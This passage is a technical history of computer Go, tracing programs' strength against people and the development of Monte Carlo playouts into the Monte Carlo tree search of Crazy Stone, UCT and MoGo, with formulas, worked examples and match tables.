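The longest record of programs against people comes from the Ing Challenge. From 1987, the program that won each year's Ing Cup could play handicap games against young trainee professionals of about amateur 6-dan strength. The prizes rose as the handicap fell, up to 40 million Taiwanese dollars (more than a million US dollars) for a win with no handicap. By the last contest, in 2000 or 2001 (sources differ), programs had won only the prizes for handicaps of eleven stones or more.

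Grace describes progress in the challenge as "a bit under a stone per year, but jumpy". The record fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and did not change for another three. Some of the jumpiness comes from the rules, since the handicaps went down in steps of two.

Luck also matters with so few games. If HandTalk's fair handicap in 1995 was fifteen stones, the old European rating formula gives it about a one in nine chance of winning at least two of its three games at thirteen. The drop in handicap from seventeen stones to thirteen may therefore overstate how much the best program improved that year.

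The average rate of improvement depends on the dates chosen. HandTalk won at eleven stones in 1997, and no program did better before the challenge ended. An improvement of six stones in the ten years from the first cup to 1997 averages 0.6 stones a year. The average up to 2000 is less than half a stone a year, so Grace's estimate fits only the years in which the record was falling.

A longer comparison gives a similar rate. HandTalk's win at eleven stones suggests a strength of about 6 kyu, and Diamond's program of 1973 was 20 to 25 kyu. That is a gain of 14 to 19 ranks in 24 years, or 0.6 to 0.8 a year. HandTalk was much weaker against people who had practised against it, but the gain is still far too large to call the whole period stagnant.

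Progress after 1997 is harder to judge. Many Faces of Go, Go4++ and Wulu won the last three Ing Cups, but none of them improved on HandTalk's eleven-stone handicap. Perhaps programs had become better at beating each other without becoming better against people. The trainees may also have learned how to play against programs. In 2003 Go++ received nine stones and beat a 5 kyu amateur, which suggests it was 14 kyu or better, but a single win is weak evidence of how much better.

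The quality of play appears to have improved. Müller's *Computer Go 1988, 1994 and 2000* compares one game between programs from each of those years. The early programs knew little beyond simple rules for surrounding territory and capturing stones. The next generation won by large margins because it was better at attack and defence. By 2000 the programs still played many inferior moves but made few major mistakes. GNU Go's gain of about half a stone over version 3.2 also suggests that programs were still improving.

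The British Go Association says that programs were still advancing in 2006 but more slowly than before, a milder claim than "stagnation", and it gives no measurements of the slowdown. If programs had kept gaining 0.6 to 0.8 ranks a year after 1997, they would have reached 1 dan between about 2005 and 2007. MoGo's nine-stone win over Myungwan Kim in 2008 suggests a strength of about 1 kyu, roughly what the old trend would have produced. On this evidence, the new programs sped up progress only if it had really slowed before them.

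## Random playouts without a search tree, 1990 to 2005

A Go program can evaluate an unfinished position by scoring only finished games. It plays random moves for both sides from that position until the game ends, counts the score, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The average score is the evaluation. Each game takes very little time because the moves don't have to be good. Programmers call this method Monte Carlo Go, because Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity by averaging random samples.

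### Expected outcome

The idea did not begin with Go. Abramson and Korf (1987), in *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions*, proposed valuing a position in any two-player game by its expected outcome, the average result if both sides play at random from there to the end:

E(s) = Σ P(t) × v(t)

s is the position, the sum covers every possible final position t, P(t) is the probability that random play from s ends in t, and v(t) is the result there. On game trees small enough to search completely, the exact expected outcome led to good decisions. In larger games, Abramson and Korf estimated it from random samples and still got reasonable play. Abramson (1990), in *Expected-outcome*, then showed that a simple random sampler could beat a standard evaluation function at Othello. Bouzy and Helmstetter (2004), in *Monte-Carlo Go Developments*, add that he used a reduced 6×6 board.

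Expected outcome assumes that the opponent replies at random, which is a serious weakness. Suppose Black can threaten a large white group, and White has ten possible replies. One saves the group and leaves Black 10 points behind. After any of the other nine, Black is 20 points ahead. The average for the threat is (9 × 20 − 10) / 10 = 17 points, but a competent White will find the right reply and leave Black 10 points behind. A quiet move that leaves Black 5 points ahead whatever White does is much better, yet its average is 12 points lower. Extra playouts don't help, because they only make the estimate of 17 more precise.

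### How Gobble chose a move

Bernd Brügmann, a physicist at the Max Planck Institute in Munich, wrote the first Go program based on playouts. He took the idea from statistical physics, and his paper, *Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993), does not cite Abramson. His program, Gobble, played on the 9×9 board. Its Go knowledge consisted of the rules plus one extra rule about eyes.

Without that extra rule, random players would fill their own eyes, no group would ever be safe, and the playouts would not end. Gobble counted an empty point as an eye if all its direct neighbours had the same colour and at most one diagonal neighbour was an enemy stone, or none at the edge. It never reduced a group from two eyes to one, and it passed when it had no other legal move. This definition of an eye is wrong in some positions, but it is quick to check. Brügmann argued that the rule gave the program very little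 skill, because a player who follows it and otherwise moves at random is still far below 30 kyu.

Gobble kept a list of moves for each player, in order of preference. In a playout, each side played the first move on its list that was still possible. After each playout, Gobble used the score to update the average for every move played in it, then sorted both lists by these averages. After the last playout, it played the move at the top of its own list.

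The all-moves-as-first method credits a playout's result to every move in it, as if each had been played first. Brügmann justified this by arguing that many Go moves are good whenever they are played. For instance, a move that saves a group is usually worth about as much on move 5 as on move 15. The method saves a lot of time. If Gobble ran 800 playouts and credited only the first move, each of the 81 points on an empty board would get about ten results. With all-moves-as-first, each move gets about 400, because each player is the first to play on a given point in about half the playouts.

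With the lists alone, Gobble could have got stuck in a poor ordering, with a good move too far down for either side to try it early. To avoid this, Brügmann used simulated annealing, a method modelled on the slow cooling of a metal. It accepts some changes for the worse, often at first and then less and less, so that it can escape from solutions that are only better than their near neighbours. After each sort, Gobble went down the list once and swapped neighbouring moves with probability p, so a move fell n places with probability pⁿ. It lowered p steadily to zero and ran the last few playouts with no swaps. It also made a few percent of the moves at random to avoid endless loops.

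On an empty small board, 10,000 of Gobble's playouts gave the centre point a value of 5.2 points and the four corners values between 0.9 and 2.1. The playouts alone were enough to show that a corner is a bad first move on a small board. The corners are equivalent by symmetry, so the differences between their values are noise.

### Twenty games against Many Faces of Go

Brügmann tested Gobble in twenty handicap games against a free version of Many Faces of Go, which its author rated at 16 kyu. With 500 to 1,000 playouts a move, Gobble needed three stones to have a chance. A second version was about one stone better. It picked the three or four most promising moves and ran a fresh set of playouts after each one.

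Brügmann estimated this version at about 25 kyu, somewhat better than a human beginner, who is typically 30 to 35 kyu after a few games. This rough estimate implies that each handicap stone on the small board was worth four or five ranks, if two stones made Gobble an even match for a 16 kyu program.

Gobble built a strong centre, while Many Faces took more territory along the edges. Gobble won only when it cut off and killed an enemy group. In the endgame it wasted many moves on threats that any opponent would answer. Judging moves by their expected outcome in random play makes this mistake likely, because a random opponent often fails to answer.

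Brügmann's evaluations were also noisy. When he evaluated one position twice with 2,000 playouts each time, the average score shifted by two points and only one move ranked among the top six both times.

### The square root and the speed of computers

As with win rates, the standard error of an average score falls with the square root of the sample size, here the number of playouts n:

standard error = σ / √n

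σ is the standard deviation of a single playout's score. Bouzy and Helmstetter found it to be about 45 points on the 9×9 board until the endgame.

Gobble took about a minute to run several hundred playouts on Brügmann's 286 PC and a few seconds on an IBM workstation. Ten years later, Bruno Bouzy's program Olga ran 7,000 playouts a second on a 2 GHz computer, and Bernard Helmstetter's Oleg ran 10,000. The table's figures for Gobble are based on 500 playouts for "several hundred" and four seconds for the workstation's "few seconds".

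| Playouts | Standard error in points | Gobble, 286 PC | Gobble, workstation | Oleg, 2 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 | 12 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 500 | 2.0 | 1 minute | 4 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 20 minutes | 80 seconds | 1 second |
| 100,000 | 0.14 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 13 minutes | 10 seconds |

On these figures, Oleg was about 1,200 times faster than Gobble on the PC and 80 times faster than Gobble on the workstation. Some of the difference came from better code. Oleg used GNU Go's optimised routines for updating the board, and Bouzy and Helmstetter thought that a first round of optimisation could make a playout program ten times faster.

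### The idea Brügmann postponed

Brügmann saw that some moves are good only as answers to particular other moves, which a single average for each move cannot capture. He suggested also storing each move's average after a particular earlier move, and then after longer and longer sequences. In the limit, the program would store the complete game tree, and the method would be equivalent to an exhaustive search, playing perfectly but very inefficiently.

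Evaluating sequences of moves took too many playouts. A 9×9 board has 81 first moves but 6,480 ordered pairs of moves, and each needs enough playouts for a reliable average. Brügmann calculated that if scores vary by 100 points, estimating a value to within one point takes about 10,000 playouts. He could run only a few hundred, so he wrote that the longer sequences would "have to be postponed".

A later experiment supports his decision. *Virtual Global Search* (Cazenave, 2006) describes a program that selected eight points and stored an average for every sequence of three moves on them. A playout counted toward a sequence if it contained the three moves in any order. With about 8,000 playouts a move, the program won 10 games out of 100 against GNU Go 3.6, while a version that stored averages only for single moves won 16. With 80,000 playouts, the three-move version won 31. Cazenave did not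 test the single-move version with that many playouts, so the extra playouts alone may explain part of the gain. At the speed of Brügmann's PC, 80,000 playouts would have taken two hours and forty minutes a move.

Brügmann's proposal also lacked a rule for spending more playouts on promising sequences. It treated all sequences of a given length alike, and a faster machine could not have changed that.

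### Olga and Oleg

Bouzy began working with playouts after Indigo, his knowledge-based program, had become very hard to improve. He and Helmstetter tested the components of Brügmann's method one at a time, in 9×9 matches of 100 games. They compared average scores, which were accurate to within about three points.

Their simplest version played each legal move, ran uniformly random playouts from the resulting position, and chose the move with the highest average. A game took more than two hours. All-moves-as-first cut this to five minutes but lost to the simplest version by an average of 13.7 points. Progressive pruning, in which Olga stopped sampling a move once its average was reliably below the best one, took ten minutes a game and beat all-moves-as-first by 4 points. In *Monte Carlo Strategies for Computer Go* (2006), Chaslot, Saito and colleagues concluded that Brügmann had adopted all-moves-as-first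 only because he lacked computing power.

Simulated annealing turned out to be unnecessary. Oleg chose each move in a playout with a probability proportional to

exp(K × v)

where v is the move's current average and K sets how strongly the program favours good moves. At K = 0 all moves are equally likely. That setting lost to K = 2 by 8.1 points, and K = 20 lost to it by 11.3, while K = 5 was the best at 2.6 points ahead. A moderate preference for good moves therefore helped. Annealing, which here meant raising K from 0 to 5 during the search, beat a constant K of 5 by only 1.6 points, well within the margin of error. Brügmann had presented annealing as the heart of his method.

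Faster computers alone would have improved this kind of program less and less. Oleg gained 12.7 points when it went from 1,000 playouts to 10,000, but only 3.2 points from the next tenfold increase. At 10,000 playouts the averages were already accurate to about half a point, and most of the remaining mistakes came from measuring a move's success against weak, partly random play.

Bouzy and Helmstetter also played their programs against Indigo and GNU Go 3.2:

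| Match on 9×9 | Winner's average margin |
|---|---|
| Olga beat Oleg | 10.4 points |
| Oleg beat Indigo | 4.9 points |
| Indigo beat Olga | 1.8 points |
| GNU Go beat Indigo | 8.7 points |
| GNU Go beat Oleg | 31.5 points |
| GNU Go beat Olga | 33.7 points |

Two programs with almost no Go knowledge were about as strong as Indigo, which Bouzy had been developing since 1991. He calls this "somewhat amazing" in *Backward history of Indigo*, his notes on the program's development. GNU Go was still far stronger than all three.

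The programs did worse on larger boards. On the 13×13 board, Olga lost to Indigo by an average of 17 points over twenty games. On the full board, Oleg used 50,000 playouts per move and took three hours per game, and it lost to GNU Go by an average of 83 points over seven games. Both samples are small, but the 83-point margin leaves little doubt that GNU Go was stronger. Oleg typically built one large connected group in the centre, with just enough territory to live, while GNU Go took the sides.

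The playout programs were weakest in local fights, where one exact sequence of moves decides the outcome. In 2005 Cazenave and Helmstetter reported in *Combining Tactical Search and Monte-Carlo in the Game of Go* that a program that also searched for such sequences was about 50 points stronger on the 9×9 board than one that used playouts alone.

### Why looking two moves ahead did not help

Bouzy and Helmstetter built versions of Olga and Oleg that ran playouts after each pair of moves, one by each side. These versions valued each of their own moves by the opponent's best reply, as in minimax, which is a natural way to stop a program from relying on bad replies. The two-move version of Olga lost to the one-move version by 2.1 points, and the two-move version of Oleg lost to its one-move version by 2.4.

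Either loss could be due to chance, but Bouzy and Helmstetter had expected a gain. The test was also slightly unfair to the two-move version of Olga, which used all-moves-as-first to save time while its opponent did not. Even with this shortcut, it took two hours a game, compared with ten minutes for its opponent.

Part of the trouble was that Oleg needed a separate average for each pair of a move and a reply. With about 80 legal moves there are more than 6,000 pairs, and running 10,000 playouts for each would have taken about an hour and three quarters to choose one move. In practice each pair got far fewer playouts, so the averages were noisy, and minimax works badly with noisy averages.

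Suppose Black makes a move to which White has eleven replies, all of which really leave the score level. The program runs 100 playouts after each reply, so each average has a standard error of 4.5 points. Some averages will be too high and others too low, and the program scores Black's move by the lowest, since that is the best result for White. Bouzy and Helmstetter calculated that the lowest of eleven such averages is typically 1.58 standard errors below the true value. The program therefore scores Black's move as losing about 7 points when it actually loses none.

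This error would do no harm if it were the same for every move, but its size depends on the replies. Suppose Black has another move that loses 2 points if White finds the one correct answer and gains 30 if White plays anything else. The correct answer scores so far below the others that noise rarely hides it, and the estimate is right on average, at −2. The program therefore prefers this move to the one that is actually even but seems to lose 7. With too few playouts, searching two moves deep can encourage the empty threats it was supposed to prevent.

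Bouzy and Helmstetter calculated that the error shrinks to 0.77 standard errors when the best reply leads the others by one standard error, to 0.27 when it leads by two, and almost to nothing when it leads by four. With 100 playouts, four standard errors is 18 points, and few moves lead by that much. The program then picks its own move with the highest estimate, which adds an error in the opposite direction. In 2006 Coulom reduced the problem by starting from the average over the replies and moving towards the best one as playouts accumulated.

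### A narrow tree that worked

Later in 2003, Bouzy got a deeper search to work by keeping it narrow. He presented it at a conference in 2004, and the paper appears in *Computers and Games*, edited by van den Herik, Björnsson and Netanyahu. Olga now used Go knowledge to propose at most seven moves. It ran playouts from each, discarded the clearly worse moves, and kept no more than three. It then generated at most seven replies to each remaining move, ran playouts after those, and repeated the process one move deeper.

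In games between versions of Olga, searching two moves deep beat searching one by 7.7 points, and three beat two by 7.6. The gain then shrank to 1.8 points for a fourth move and 1.0 for a fifth. Gains were also smaller against GNU Go 3.2. Averaged over several search widths, Olga lost to it by 6.6 points at depth one and 3.7 at depth three, and Olga's share of wins rose from 35 to 40 percent.

In its earlier match against the same version of GNU Go, Olga had lost by 33.7 points. Most of the improvement since then was present at depth one, on a computer only a fifth faster, so the tree and the hardware contributed little to it. The most likely cause is the Go knowledge that Bouzy had added in the meantime to choose the candidate moves and to make the playouts less random.

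Olga's tree had two limitations. If the program discarded a good move because of a few unlucky playouts, the deeper search could not recover it. The program also stored a whole board and its analysis for each position in the tree, so it ran out of memory when it searched six moves deep and kept six moves in each position.

Indigo used this search to finish fourth of ten programs on the 9×9 board at the 2003 Computer Olympiad, and it came third in 2005. On the full board, it was ranked only 17 kyu on KGS in late 2005.

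### Why the idea took so long

Slow machines explain some of the delay. Brügmann's PC could not run enough playouts to test longer sequences or handle the full board. Yet the workstation figures in the table suggest that 10,000 playouts took about 80 seconds in 1993. At that rate a 9×9 game with 35 moves a side would have taken about 47 minutes, less than half the time the simplest version of Olga needed in 2003. A programmer could have repeated many of Bouzy and Helmstetter's experiments ten years earlier, though a match of 100 games would have taken more than three days. By 2001 slow hardware was an even weaker explanation. Bouzy was then developing Indigo on a 450 MHz PC, which, going by clock speed alone, could have run 10,000 playouts in four or five seconds.

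Few people tried random playouts. Bouzy and Helmstetter discuss only Abramson and Brügmann as earlier work, along with Vegos, a then-recent program based on Gobble's ideas. Even in 2006, Chaslot and colleagues named just eight Monte Carlo Go programs, when up to forty Go programs of all kinds competed on internet servers.

The early results gave programmers little reason to adopt random playouts. Gobble played at about 25 kyu, while the newest version of Many Faces had earned a 12 kyu rating against people online. Brügmann admitted that the idea "may sound ridiculous" at first sight, and he recommended combining it with patterns and local searches rather than using it to replace them. Random sampling also seemed less natural in Go than in poker or backgammon, which have hidden cards or dice. Bouzy writes that Indigo's improvements from 2003 to 2005 convinced other Go programmers of the method's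 value.

Low expectations can explain much of the wait between 1993 and 2003, but not the three years that followed. By then several programmers were working on playouts, and their computers ran thousands a second. Processor speeds rose only modestly, from 2 GHz for Bouzy and Helmstetter to 3 GHz for Chaslot and colleagues in 2006. The programs still lost to GNU Go more often than they won. They lacked a good way to concentrate playouts on promising parts of the tree without permanently discarding other moves.

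Researchers in another field already had part of the answer. In *An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Solving Markov Decision Processes*, Chang, Fu and Marcus (2002) studied problems in which one decision-maker takes a series of actions with uncertain results. Their algorithm used the samples so far to choose which action to sample next. It drew on work on multi-armed bandits, which studies how to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. They proved that the algorithm's average error shrinks towards zero at the rate (ln N)/N, where N is the number of samples in each state it visits.

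The algorithm needed changes before it could be used for Go, because it did not account for an opponent and looked a fixed number of steps ahead. According to the 2005 journal version, its worst-case running time grows as (|A| × N)^H, where |A| is the number of actions, N is the number of samples and H is the number of steps. With 80 actions, 100 samples and three steps, this expression equals about 500 billion.

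## The two algorithms of 2006 that joined playouts to a search tree

Brügmann's planned tree would have spread playouts too thinly, and Bouzy's narrow one could permanently discard a good move. In 2006 two algorithms concentrated playouts without discarding any move. Rémi Coulom, a researcher in Lille, wrote one for his Go program Crazy Stone. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, in Budapest, devised the other, called UCT, as a general planning method. Both are forms of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree one playout at a time and sends more playouts to the moves that have done best.

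### The loop that both algorithms share

The program starts with a tree that contains only the present position, then repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. **Select.** It moves down the tree from the present position. At each node it favours moves that have done well so far, but sometimes picks one that it has rarely tried.
2. **Expand.** When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node for it.
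3. **Play out.** It runs a playout from there and scores the result.
4. **Back up.** It adds the result to the record of every node it passed through.

At the end it plays the move with the best record.

Gelly and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of twelve playouts, nine of which Black has won. Black has three possible moves, with records of 0 wins in 1 playout, 6 in 7 and 2 in 3. A simple program that always follows the best record would start its thirteenth playout with the 6-in-7 move. White has tried two replies to that move, and Black has won 3 in 4 playouts after one and 2 in 2 after the other. The program chooses the 3-in-4 reply because it is better for White. Two moves further down it reaches the edge of the tree, adds a node and plays the game out. If Black loses, the records on the path become 9 in 13, 6 in 8, 3 in 5 and so on, which makes White's reply look better and Black's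 first move slightly worse.

The tree corrects the main weakness of plain playouts, their assumption of a random opponent. In the earlier example, a threat leaves Black 10 points behind if White finds the one correct answer and 20 ahead otherwise, and plain playouts value it at 17 points. In a tree, the correct answer soon has the best record for White, so it receives more of the playouts. Once it gets half of them, the average for the threat falls to 5 points. At nine-tenths it is −7, and it keeps moving towards −10, the minimax value. Adding playouts in a tree therefore corrects the estimate instead of only making it more precise.

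Plaat, who learned to program games when minimax was standard, calls MCTS a paradigm shift. MCTS uses earlier results to choose what to examine next, scores positions by sampling instead of with a hand-made evaluation function, and passes averages up the tree instead of the best score. Minimax programmers had tried to make their searches examine every move, because a harmless-looking move can lead to an attack many moves later, whereas MCTS is designed to leave most moves almost unexamined.

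### How Crazy Stone divided its playouts

Coulom began writing Crazy Stone in July 2005, according to Game AI Forum's *Crazy Stone*. For each position in the tree, the program stored the number of playouts that had passed through it, the sum of their scores and the sum of the squared scores. It used these to calculate the average score and estimate how uncertain that average was. Until a position on the 9×9 board had 81 visits, equal to the number of points on the board, the program chose moves there as it did in playouts. After that, it favoured moves with better records.

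Coulom wanted to give each move playouts according to its probability of being better than the current best move. With the moves numbered from 0, best first, the program selected move i with a probability proportional to

uᵢ = exp(−2.4 × (μ₀ − μᵢ) / √(2(σ₀² + σᵢ²))) + εᵢ

μᵢ is the move's estimated value in points, σᵢ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and εᵢ is a small constant. Suppose the best move leads another by 4 points, and both estimates have an uncertainty of 4 points. Leaving out ε, the weaker move has a weight of exp(−1.2), or 0.30, compared with 1 for the best. If more playouts halve both uncertainties and the lead stays at 4 points, the weight falls to 0.09. The program therefore spreads its playouts widely while it knows little and concentrates them as the estimates become reliable.

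The constant ε keeps every move's weight above zero. With 80 legal moves, ε is at least about a thousandth. It is roughly ten times larger for an atari, a move that leaves an enemy block with a single liberty. An atari often forces an answer, and its real value may not appear until after the next move. Coulom found the formula for ε by trial and error, after studying Crazy Stone's tactical mistakes.

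He avoided discarding moves because progressive pruning, which Bouzy had used, relies on a move's future playouts resembling its past ones, and in a growing tree they do not. A move can look bad for hundreds of playouts until the search finds a strong follow-up and the move's average rises. If the program has already pruned the move, the search cannot find that follow-up.

Coulom also considered statistical formulas for dividing samples between options. One is designed only to identify the best option. If two moves have equally variable results, it splits the playouts evenly between them, even when one is far ahead. Coulom thought this was wrong inside a tree, where the program also needs an accurate value for the position itself. That value depends mainly on the better move, so the better move should get more playouts.

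Crazy Stone's playouts also chose moves at random with unequal probabilities. An ordinary move had a weight of 1. A move that saved a block from immediate capture gained 1,000 for each stone in the block, and a capture gained 10,000 for each stone it took. If the captured block had been threatening to capture a neighbour, the program added another 100,000 per stone. Coulom chose these numbers arbitrarily and did not test others.

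### Averaging, maximising and a mixture of the two

After each playout, Crazy Stone had to update its estimate of each position's value. The average of all the playouts through a position is too low for the player who is about to move, because it includes playouts spent on bad moves. The value of the best-looking move is too high when there are few playouts, the same error that had affected the two-move versions of Olga and Oleg.

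Coulom measured both errors. He picked 1,500 positions at random from games Crazy Stone had played against itself, and searched each one with 524,288 playouts. Every time the number of playouts doubled, he recorded the data each method needed to calculate a value. He then compared each method's value with the value his own method, Mix, gave after twice as many playouts. The table shows the root-mean-square error in points, with the average error in brackets. A negative average means the method undervalued positions.

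| Playouts | Average | Mix | Best move's value | Most-played move's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.44 (−3.32) | 5.29 (−1.43) | 41.70 (+37.00) | 39.60 (+35.30) |
| 512 | 7.56 (−5.84) | 4.08 (−1.70) | 14.90 (+12.70) | 13.90 (+11.90) |
| 1,024 | 6.26 (−4.86) | 3.06 (+0.13) | 9.48 (+7.91) | 8.82 (+7.41) |
| 4,096 | 2.84 (−1.55) | 2.05 (+0.69) | 4.48 (+3.33) | 3.94 (+2.91) |
| 16,384 | 2.34 (−0.57) | 2.10 (−0.19) | 2.45 (+0.01) | 2.40 (−0.30) |
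| 65,536 | 2.03 (−0.50) | 1.70 (+0.01) | 1.83 (+0.23) | 1.88 (+0.01) |
| 262,144 | 1.85 (−0.58) | 1.39 (−0.02) | 1.49 (+0.25) | 1.51 (+0.07) |

With 128 playouts, taking the best move's value overrates a position by 37 points on average, on a board with only 81 points. The plain average is far more accurate at this stage, but it improves slowly, and by 65,536 playouts the best move's value has the smaller error. Mix has the smallest error in every row. Its advantage over the average is greatest at around 1,000 playouts, where its error is half as large.

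Mix starts close to the average and moves towards the value of the most-played move as evidence for that move builds up. In the usual case, where the most-played move also has the highest value, the formula is

value = (n × v + w × m) / (n + w)

v is the value of that move and n is its number of playouts. m is the average for the whole position. The weight w is 162 on the 9×9 board until the position has had 1,296 playouts, and from then on it grows in proportion to the total.

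Suppose the leading move has a value of 20 points after only 10 playouts, and the average for the position is 4. Mix gives (200 + 648) / 172, or 4.9 points, so the lucky start has little effect. Later, the position has had 1,200 playouts, 1,000 of them for this move. The move's value is now 12 points and the average is 10. Mix gives (12,000 + 1,620) / 1,162, or 11.7 points, which is close to the move's own value.

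The comparison slightly favours Mix, because Mix also supplied the reference values and Coulom had tuned it on similar data. This bias cannot explain a difference between 5 points and 40, but the small differences in the bottom rows may mean little.

Accuracy with few playouts mattered even though Crazy Stone ran many. On a desktop PC, it ran about 17,000 playouts a second from an empty 9×9 board, or more than 100,000 a move in a game with four minutes of thinking time and 35 moves a side. At the top of the tree, all the methods would have given similar values. But the playouts divide at every branch, so a position several moves down may have had only a few hundred.

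### Crazy Stone's first results

Crazy Stone won the formal division of the tenth computer Go tournament on KGS, ahead of eight other programs that included GNU Go. Coulom called the result spectacular but thought luck was probably one of the main reasons for it, since the tournament had only six rounds. He then ran matches of 100 games on the 9×9 board:

| Player | Opponent | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
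| Crazy Stone, 5 minutes a game | Indigo 2005, 8 minutes a game | 61% |
| Indigo 2005, 8 minutes a game | GNU Go 3.6 | 28% |
| Crazy Stone, 4 minutes a game | GNU Go 3.6 | 25% |
| Crazy Stone, 8 minutes a game | GNU Go 3.6 | 32% |
| Crazy Stone, 16 minutes a game | GNU Go 3.6 | 36% |

The margins of 4 to 5 percentage points that Coulom labels 95 percent intervals are one standard error for 100 games, so the real 95 percent intervals are about twice as wide. Crazy Stone's true win rate against Indigo could have been anywhere from 51 to 71 percent, a lead of about 10 to 150 Elo points. Even the rise from 25 to 36 percent with longer thinking time is less than two standard errors.

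These results are a modest start for such a famous algorithm. With eight minutes a game, Crazy Stone did only four percentage points better against GNU Go than Indigo had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GNU Go won most of the games, although it used only about 22 seconds per game.

Crazy Stone's result against Indigo is more impressive given how little Go knowledge it used. Indigo used Go knowledge both to select candidate moves and to guide playouts. Crazy Stone had only simple rules about captures and eyes, and was less than a year old. Coulom acknowledged that the programs differed in too many ways for the match to isolate the effect of the tree search. He suspected that Indigo's pruning caused tactical errors that Crazy Stone could exploit.

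Crazy Stone lost to GNU Go mostly because of tactics too deep for it, such as ladders and long capturing races, and won when it judged the whole board better. Knowledge-based programs had the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

At the 2006 Computer Olympiad in Turin, Crazy Stone won the gold medal on the 9×9 board with 17 points from 20 games. On the full 19×19 board it scored 2 out of 10. In the slides *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, Coulom (2007) rates tree search without patterns at about 10 kyu on the 9×9 board and about 30 kyu on the full board.

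Coulom wrote in his 2006 paper that for the full 19×19 board, "an approach based on a global tree search does not seem reasonable". He suggested searching over tactical goals instead of single moves, as Cazenave and Helmstetter had done.

### UCB1 and UCT

In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, Kocsis and Szepesvári started from the more general problem of planning a series of actions with uncertain results. They wanted a method that would rarely be badly wrong if stopped early and would find the best action given enough time. They noted that the game programs of the day either chose actions uniformly or used rules of thumb that offered no guarantees.

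Their solution treats every position in the tree as a separate multi-armed bandit. Each move is a slot machine, and each playout through the move is one play on it. The gambler's difficulty is that playing the machine with the best record may mean overlooking a better one, while testing the others costs money. UCB1, a rule that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, gives each machine a score and plays the one with the highest. In the form that Go programmers use, the score is

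W / N + c × √(ln t / N)

W is the number of wins for the move, N is the move's number of playouts, t is the total number of playouts for all moves in the position, and c is a constant. The original rule sets c to √2. The first term of the score is the move's average result, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the move gets more playouts. UCT, short for "UCB applied to trees", uses this rule at every node.

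Here is an example with c = 1 and 100 playouts divided among three moves:

| Move | Wins | Playouts | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 15 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.18 |

UCT tries C next, although A has the best average, because ten playouts are too few to judge C reliably. If C loses its next five playouts, its score drops to 0.890 while B's rises to 0.894, so B gets the next playout. The bonus for a neglected move keeps rising with the logarithm of t, so the program always returns to it eventually, but less and less often.

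The constant c controls how much the program experiments. With c = 0.2, the scores in the example would be about 0.66 for A, 0.58 for B and 0.64 for C, and the program would continue with A. If c is too small, the program may neglect a good move for a very long time after a few early losses. If c is too large, it wastes playouts on moves that earlier playouts have already shown are probably bad.

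UCT chooses moves deterministically, while Crazy Stone drew them at random according to their weights. Crazy Stone's formula resembles Boltzmann exploration, another bandit method, which also gives better moves exponentially higher probabilities. Kocsis and Szepesvári tried a strategy based on Boltzmann exploration on their own test problems and found it significantly weaker than upper confidence bounds. They did not test Crazy Stone's formula, which also adjusts for the uncertainty of each estimate.

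UCT backs up the plain average, which Coulom had described as simple but very inefficient. It can do this because UCB1 gives the best move a growing share of the playouts, which pulls the average towards that move's value. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the probability of choosing a wrong move falls to zero as the number of playouts grows.

They tested UCT on artificial games in which every move has a hidden number, and the sum of the numbers at the end decides the winner. One set of games had two choices per move and lasted 20 moves, and another had eight choices per move and lasted eight moves. They averaged the results over 200 random trees, with 200 searches of each. UCT found the correct move after examining about as many final positions as alpha-beta. The number of positions it needed grew roughly with the square root of the size of the tree, as it does for alpha-beta with good move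 ordering.

Playouts without a tree levelled off at a substantial error rate. A version that used minimax values instead of averages did even worse in these tests, although it would have found the right move eventually. Bouzy and Helmstetter had found a similar weakness in Go. In a second experiment, a boat had to find the fastest route across a grid in changing winds, and UCT needed far fewer samples than the two rival methods. Kocsis and Szepesvári did not test UCT on Go, though they planned to use it in real game programs.

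### MoGo brings UCT to Go

MoGo, written by a group of French researchers, was the first Go program to use UCT. Wang and Gelly, in *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, explain that MoGo took its rule for choosing moves from UCT and its way of growing the tree from Crazy Stone. The original UCT stored every position in each simulated game. MoGo added only one node per playout, which saved memory and made the playouts faster.

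MoGo counted a win as 1 and a loss as 0, whatever the margin, because Wang and Gelly thought this was much more robust than using the score in points. It also used a refinement of UCB1 that accounts for how much each move's results vary. If a move almost always wins or almost always loses, this rule reduces its bonus, since a few playouts are enough to judge it.

Gelly, Wang and colleagues (2006) report that MoGo had a 9×9 rating of 1650 on CGOS in July 2006, when its playouts were still almost uniformly random. The server assigns GNU Go a rating of 1800. In early August MoGo was the top-rated program at 1920, and by November it had reached 2200. The programmers changed much else in those months, including the playouts, so the 550-point increase does not measure the value of UCT.

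MoGo did not overtake Crazy Stone immediately. The *Sixteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2006) reports that MoGo lost its opening game in its first KGS tournament, in July 2006, while Crazy Stone went undefeated through eight rounds of the 9×9 division. In the *Seventeenth KGS Computer Go Tournament*, Crazy Stone won on the 9×9 board and came second on the 13×13, while MoGo came fourth on both. The two programs had different playouts as well as different trees, so these results don't show which search algorithm was better.

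MoGo's programmers also had doubts about searching all of a large board. Later in 2006 they entered two versions in a 19×19 event that gave each side more than eleven hours per game. According to the *First KGS Slow Computer Go Tournament* (KGS, 2006), one version used UCT over the whole board, the other used only a local form of it, and the local version won. Five rounds are weak evidence, but the result fits Coulom's view that a global search was too much on a 19×19 board.

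### Who knew of whose work

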